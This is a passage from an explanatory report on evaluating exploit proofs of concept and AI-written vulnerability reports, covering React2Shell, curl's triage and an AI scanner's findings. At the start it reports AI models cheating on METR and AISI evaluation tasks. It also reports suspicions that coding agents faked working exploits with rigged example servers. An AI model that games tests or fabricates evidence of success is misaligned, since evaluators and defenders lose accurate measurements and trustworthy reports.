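| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
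| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task properly, but nobody knows whether that's true once it has taken a shortcut. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

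METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, while in AISI's tests GPT-5.4 had a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol. METR may not have tested GPT-5.4 in the same way, and the two organisations used different tasks and definitions. A cheating rate measured with one set of instructions and one set of reviewers may therefore not hold for the same model in another test.

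## Judging exploits outside the laboratory: React2Shell and vulnerability triage

CAISI's reviewers could check a doubtful result against the transcript and an official solution, but people who defend real systems often have only a stranger's PoC and a few hours to decide whether to trust it. Many were in this position in December 2025, after React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) was disclosed.

React is a JavaScript library for building websites. Newer versions can run partly on the website's server, and React2Shell is a flaw that let an attacker run code there without logging in. The flaw has a CVSS score of 10, the highest possible. Lachlan Davidson, who discovered it, reported it to Meta on 29 November, and the React team released a patch on 3 December. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), Davidson writes that a real public proof of concept (PoC) began circulating about 30 hours later. False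 PoCs spread much sooner, and Davidson published a warning about them early on 4 December.

### PoCs that needed a specially built server

A website that uses React in this way keeps a list of the functions that a visitor's browser may ask the server to run. The false PoCs requested functions that execute code, run system commands or write files. This works only if the developer has put such a function on the list, which would be dangerous even without the flaw. Next.js, a widely used framework built on React, manages the list itself and doesn't include these functions.

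The security company Miggo ran one of these PoCs against ordinary Next.js applications, and nothing happened. The PoC came with its own example server, which loaded React's real code but gave it an invented list that included a dangerous function. Miggo counted about a dozen copies of the same idea.

These PoCs ran the target's real code, unlike PoC-Gym's simulated attacks. On the example server, a runtime check would have found the planted sign, and a call-stack check would have found React. But no outsider could have made the same request work on a normal website. Miggo's analysis implies that the patch didn't block this kind of request, so testing the PoCs on both the vulnerable and patched versions would probably have exposed them.

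### Who was misled

Davidson reports that publications and even some vulnerability databases cited the false PoCs. The PoCs also confused specialists. The patch was about 700 lines long and mixed the repair with unrelated changes. Miggo's researchers write that they and researchers at Datadog spent time on a change that looked suspicious but led nowhere. When PoCs appeared that didn't fit their understanding of the code, Miggo's researchers wondered whether they had missed something.

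Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) saw many attackers trying public PoCs that don't work in practice. The failed attempts filled server logs with noise that could hide more capable attacks.

Davidson mainly worried that someone would test a website with a false PoC, see nothing happen and conclude that the site was safe. This is plausible, but these accounts include no example of a site that stayed unpatched for that reason.

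The opposite mistake was also possible. Later on 4 December, Davidson praised some scanners for detecting unpatched Next.js sites, but warned that many reports based on their results might be false positives. Some hosting providers had added runtime protection that blocked the attack, so a site could have the vulnerable version without being exploitable. Davidson couldn't yet share a way to tell for certain whether a site was exploitable, and advised anyone in doubt to patch.

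### Were the false PoCs written by AI?

None of these accounts shows that a model wrote any particular false PoC. Davidson calls the PoCs invalid without mentioning AI. Baines, in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, calls the first wave "almost entirely useless AI-generated exploits" but doesn't explain how anyone could tell that AI generated them. Miggo suspects that a model was responsible because the example server resembles the work of a coding agent that will do anything to make its program succeed.

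That suspicion is reasonable, but the mistake is weak evidence for it. Miggo's researchers had misread the patch in the same way, so a person could have made the same mistake when writing a PoC.

Baines works for VulnCheck, which manually reviews public exploits before adding them to its database. By noon on 10 December, the company had approved 128 React2Shell exploits on GitHub and blocked 127. The blocked exploits may include malicious or misleading repositories as well as PoCs that failed, and the approved ones include tools that only detect the flaw or leak information. Baines doesn't report how many people reviewed each exploit or how often they disagreed.

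The split was not even throughout. According to Baines, almost every PoC was useless until someone published a working one on the afternoon of 4 December and others began to build on it. A defender who picked a PoC at random on the first day therefore had much less than a 50% chance of getting a real one. Popularity would have been little help in choosing among the later ones, since 93 of the 128 approved repositories had at most one star, GitHub's equivalent of a "like".

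### How a false PoC becomes a detection rule

Defenders also use PoCs to write detection rules, which search network traffic for signs of an attack. *The PoC Pollution Problem* (h0wdy and hrbrmstr, 2025), an article for the security company GreyNoise, describes the usual steps. An analyst finds a PoC, confirms that it works on a vulnerable system, studies the traffic it produces, writes a rule to match it and tests the rule.

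If the analyst skips the second step, the rule will match whatever the PoC sends. In the article's hypothetical example, five AI-generated PoCs for the same flaw all send their attack to the same wrong address on a web server. A rule based on them checks that address and misses real attacks, which go to a different one. It may also flag harmless traffic. Testing the rule with the same PoCs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the rule would detect them all.

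The article gives two examples from July 2025, both of which h0wdy caught before writing a rule. In the first, h0wdy was looking into a flaw in a Cisco product and found PoCs on GitHub that attacked a different part of the product from the one the original researchers had described. Colleagues at VulnCheck confirmed that something was wrong. h0wdy estimates that without their help, the PoCs could have wasted a whole day.

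The second example came from recorded network traffic. Someone had sent an attack for another Cisco flaw to an address mentioned only in passing in the published research. The researchers who wrote the original exploit confirmed that this version couldn't work, partly because it contained the wrong kind of commands. h0wdy considers both exploits AI-generated, but is again judging by their appearance.

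GreyNoise's article recommends comparing several independent PoCs and starting from known attack traffic instead of PoC code. Both are sensible, but neither replaces running the PoC on a vulnerable system. A dozen React2Shell PoCs agreed because people had copied them. The second Cisco example and the failed attempts that AWS saw were both real traffic, so a rule based on traffic can also describe an attack that doesn't work. Such a rule still detects people who try the broken exploit.

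### How many public PoCs people can reproduce

The best measurements of public PoCs come from a study by Dang and colleagues, in which participants could directly reproduce only 42 of 150 flaws (28%). Dang and colleagues drew the 150 at random from flaws with a published PoC, covering the years 2003 to 2024 and 32 types of vulnerability. The abstract mentions eight participants, but the description of the method lists ten, in two groups. Each group attempted all 150 flaws. When their results differed, the groups discussed the case and tried again until they agreed.

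When the first attempt failed, participants repaired what they could. Dang and colleagues count another 76 successes from this stage, for a total of 118 (79%). In 27 cases participants combined several reports on the same flaw, and in most of the others a language model helped, usually by supplying missing details. Reproducing a flaw took an average of 3 hours if the PoC was code and 5.5 hours if it was a series of manual steps, not counting software setup.

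In 22 of the 32 failures, the participants couldn't rebuild the environment, for instance because the vulnerable version was no longer available, so the failures don't mean that 21% of public PoCs are fake. The 28% and VulnCheck's 50% therefore measure different things. Dang and colleagues measured the usability of PoCs written mostly before language models could write them well, while VulnCheck's reviewers were removing bad exploits for one new flaw.

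Dang and colleagues also used software to search 456,194 PoC reports for nine kinds of information. Only 0.8% of the reports contained a recognisable description of how to tell that the PoC has worked. The true share may be higher, since some authors show the result in an image or video. But people who run a typical public PoC apparently have to decide for themselves what counts as success.

Running an unknown PoC can also be dangerous. *SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025) examined 20,433 PoC repositories on GitHub and estimated that about 2.5% were malicious, meaning they attack the person who runs them.

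### From invented crashes to real bugs

Software maintainers face a similar problem when strangers report flaws to them. They have to sort the reports into vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs and mistakes, a process called triage. The curl project, which makes a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, has described its triage in unusual detail. curl has perhaps 30 billion installations.

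In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes a security team of seven experienced maintainers who received three or four reports a week. Assessing a report took from hours to several days, usually involved several people, and rarely confirmed a valid vulnerability.

Many reports in 2025 were what Stenberg called AI slop. Slides for a 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examine one that described a flaw in a nonexistent function, a crash that never happened and invented output from a debugging tool. Running the attack would have exposed the report, but someone would still have had to spend time doing it. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that Stenberg tried requiring people to disclose their use of AI, and also tried banning them and shaming them in public. None of this was enough, and curl stopped paying rewards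 for reports at the start of February 2026.

In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) describes an increase in both the number and quality of reports from March. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In his weekly update in late October, Stenberg counted about ten new reports a day. Even if each took one person four hours, ten reports would fill a working day for five people.

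By then, every recent report had involved AI to some extent, and slop had practically disappeared. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that the reports are typically accurate and often include a good PoC, but are far too long. He adds that the models, like human reporters, are still bad at telling a vulnerability from a bug and at judging its severity.

In 2025, the hard part was often finding out whether the claimed effect had occurred, which a runtime check can settle. In late 2026, the effect usually does occur, and the hard part is deciding whether it matters. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complains of reports that combine curl's many options in ways no real application is likely to. Other reports describe a failure that happens every time, so any developer who wrote such a program would notice it at once. A PoC can demonstrate either kind of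 problem without showing that any user is at risk.

### Forty-five findings from Anthropic's scanner

The most recent results come from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. A curl maintainer signed the project up in late October. On 5 November, curl received an automatic email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a PoC, plus 23 findings that the scanner itself classed as ordinary bugs. It rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the rest as low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the maintainers' initial verdicts:

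| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested repair would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified something worth fixing, but the maintainers considered only five (11%) to be vulnerabilities. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but that the scanner classifies bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. About 43% of all the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs.

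Measured agreement on severity depends on how far apart two ratings can be and still count as agreeing. The maintainers lowered the one medium rating to low. If they left the other four vulnerabilities at low, as Stenberg's wording suggests, they agreed exactly with the scanner on 4 of 45 ratings (9%). But if "not a vulnerability" counts as the level below low, all 45 of the scanner's ratings were within one level of the maintainers' ratings. A statistic that allows a one-level difference would therefore show complete agreement and hide the dispute.

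The maintainers reviewed every finding that the scanner had labelled a vulnerability but hadn't yet analysed the 23 ordinary bugs, so they would have missed any vulnerability it had underrated. The review also wasn't blind, because every maintainer knew how the scanner had labelled these findings, and the email gave its overall ratings before the assessment began. Anchoring should have made them accept more findings, yet they rejected 40.

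One reason may be that curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. Some of the 36 bugs might have qualified a few months earlier, so the comparison with the 43% is also less exact. Wunder and colleagues asked people to rate the same flaws twice and found that severity ratings vary even when the rules stay the same.

Maintainers also have an interest in the outcome, but it is the opposite of the PoCGen labeller's. Each confirmed vulnerability means more work for an exhausted team, and Stenberg says he intends to refuse more of them if they don't hurt any users. This could be a sound correction to overeager reporting, or it could lead the team to dismiss real vulnerabilities. Outsiders can judge for themselves, because curl now publishes these reports and invites comments on its assessments.

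An earlier result from an Anthropic model was similar but much smaller. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered open-source projects access to its Mythos model through the Linux Foundation. The resulting report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In a post quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg found the word amusing because the AI had confirmed them itself. Only one of the five became a CVE, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells a competing tool.

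That result also gave little idea of how many flaws remained. AISLE reports that the news prompted a wave of research, and that a later version of curl came with 18 CVEs, the most for any release. A benchmark such as CyberGym starts from known flaws, so its developers can count how many an agent misses. Nobody has a complete list of curl's flaws, so a reviewer who rejects a finding can't look up whether that was right.

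### When the two mistakes cost different amounts

A benchmark usually counts a false positive and a false negative as one mistake each, but in real use one can do far more harm than the other. For React2Shell, a missed flaw could let a stranger take over a server, while an unnecessary update normally takes a little work. Suppose that missing the flaw is 99 times as bad as updating unnecessarily. Updating is then the better choice whenever the chance that the site is vulnerable is above 1%, so its owner shouldn't wait for a PoC to settle the question.

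But responding in haste can also cause harm. On 5 December, Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, suffered a serious network failure because of a change it had made to detect and block React2Shell attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's account does not connect this failure to the false PoCs.

For a minor flaw in curl, by contrast, wrongly accepting a report is probably worse than wrongly rejecting it. If maintainers accept it, they have to write an advisory, and organisations around the world have to respond to a vulnerability that threatens nobody. If they reject it, the harm to users is probably small, and the team may still fix the problem as an ordinary bug.

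Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public and to keep only the more serious ones private. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will share the work, but admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. Under this policy, underrating a serious flaw does more harm than overrating a minor one, because attackers can read about the serious flaw before a fix exists, while the minor one just stays private until the team corrects the rating. Stenberg thinks underrating is unlikely, because reporters almost never understate a problem.

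The maintainers' decision isn't always final. curl considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but if it refuses an identifier for a real vulnerability, someone else can assign one through the CVE Program's appeals process.
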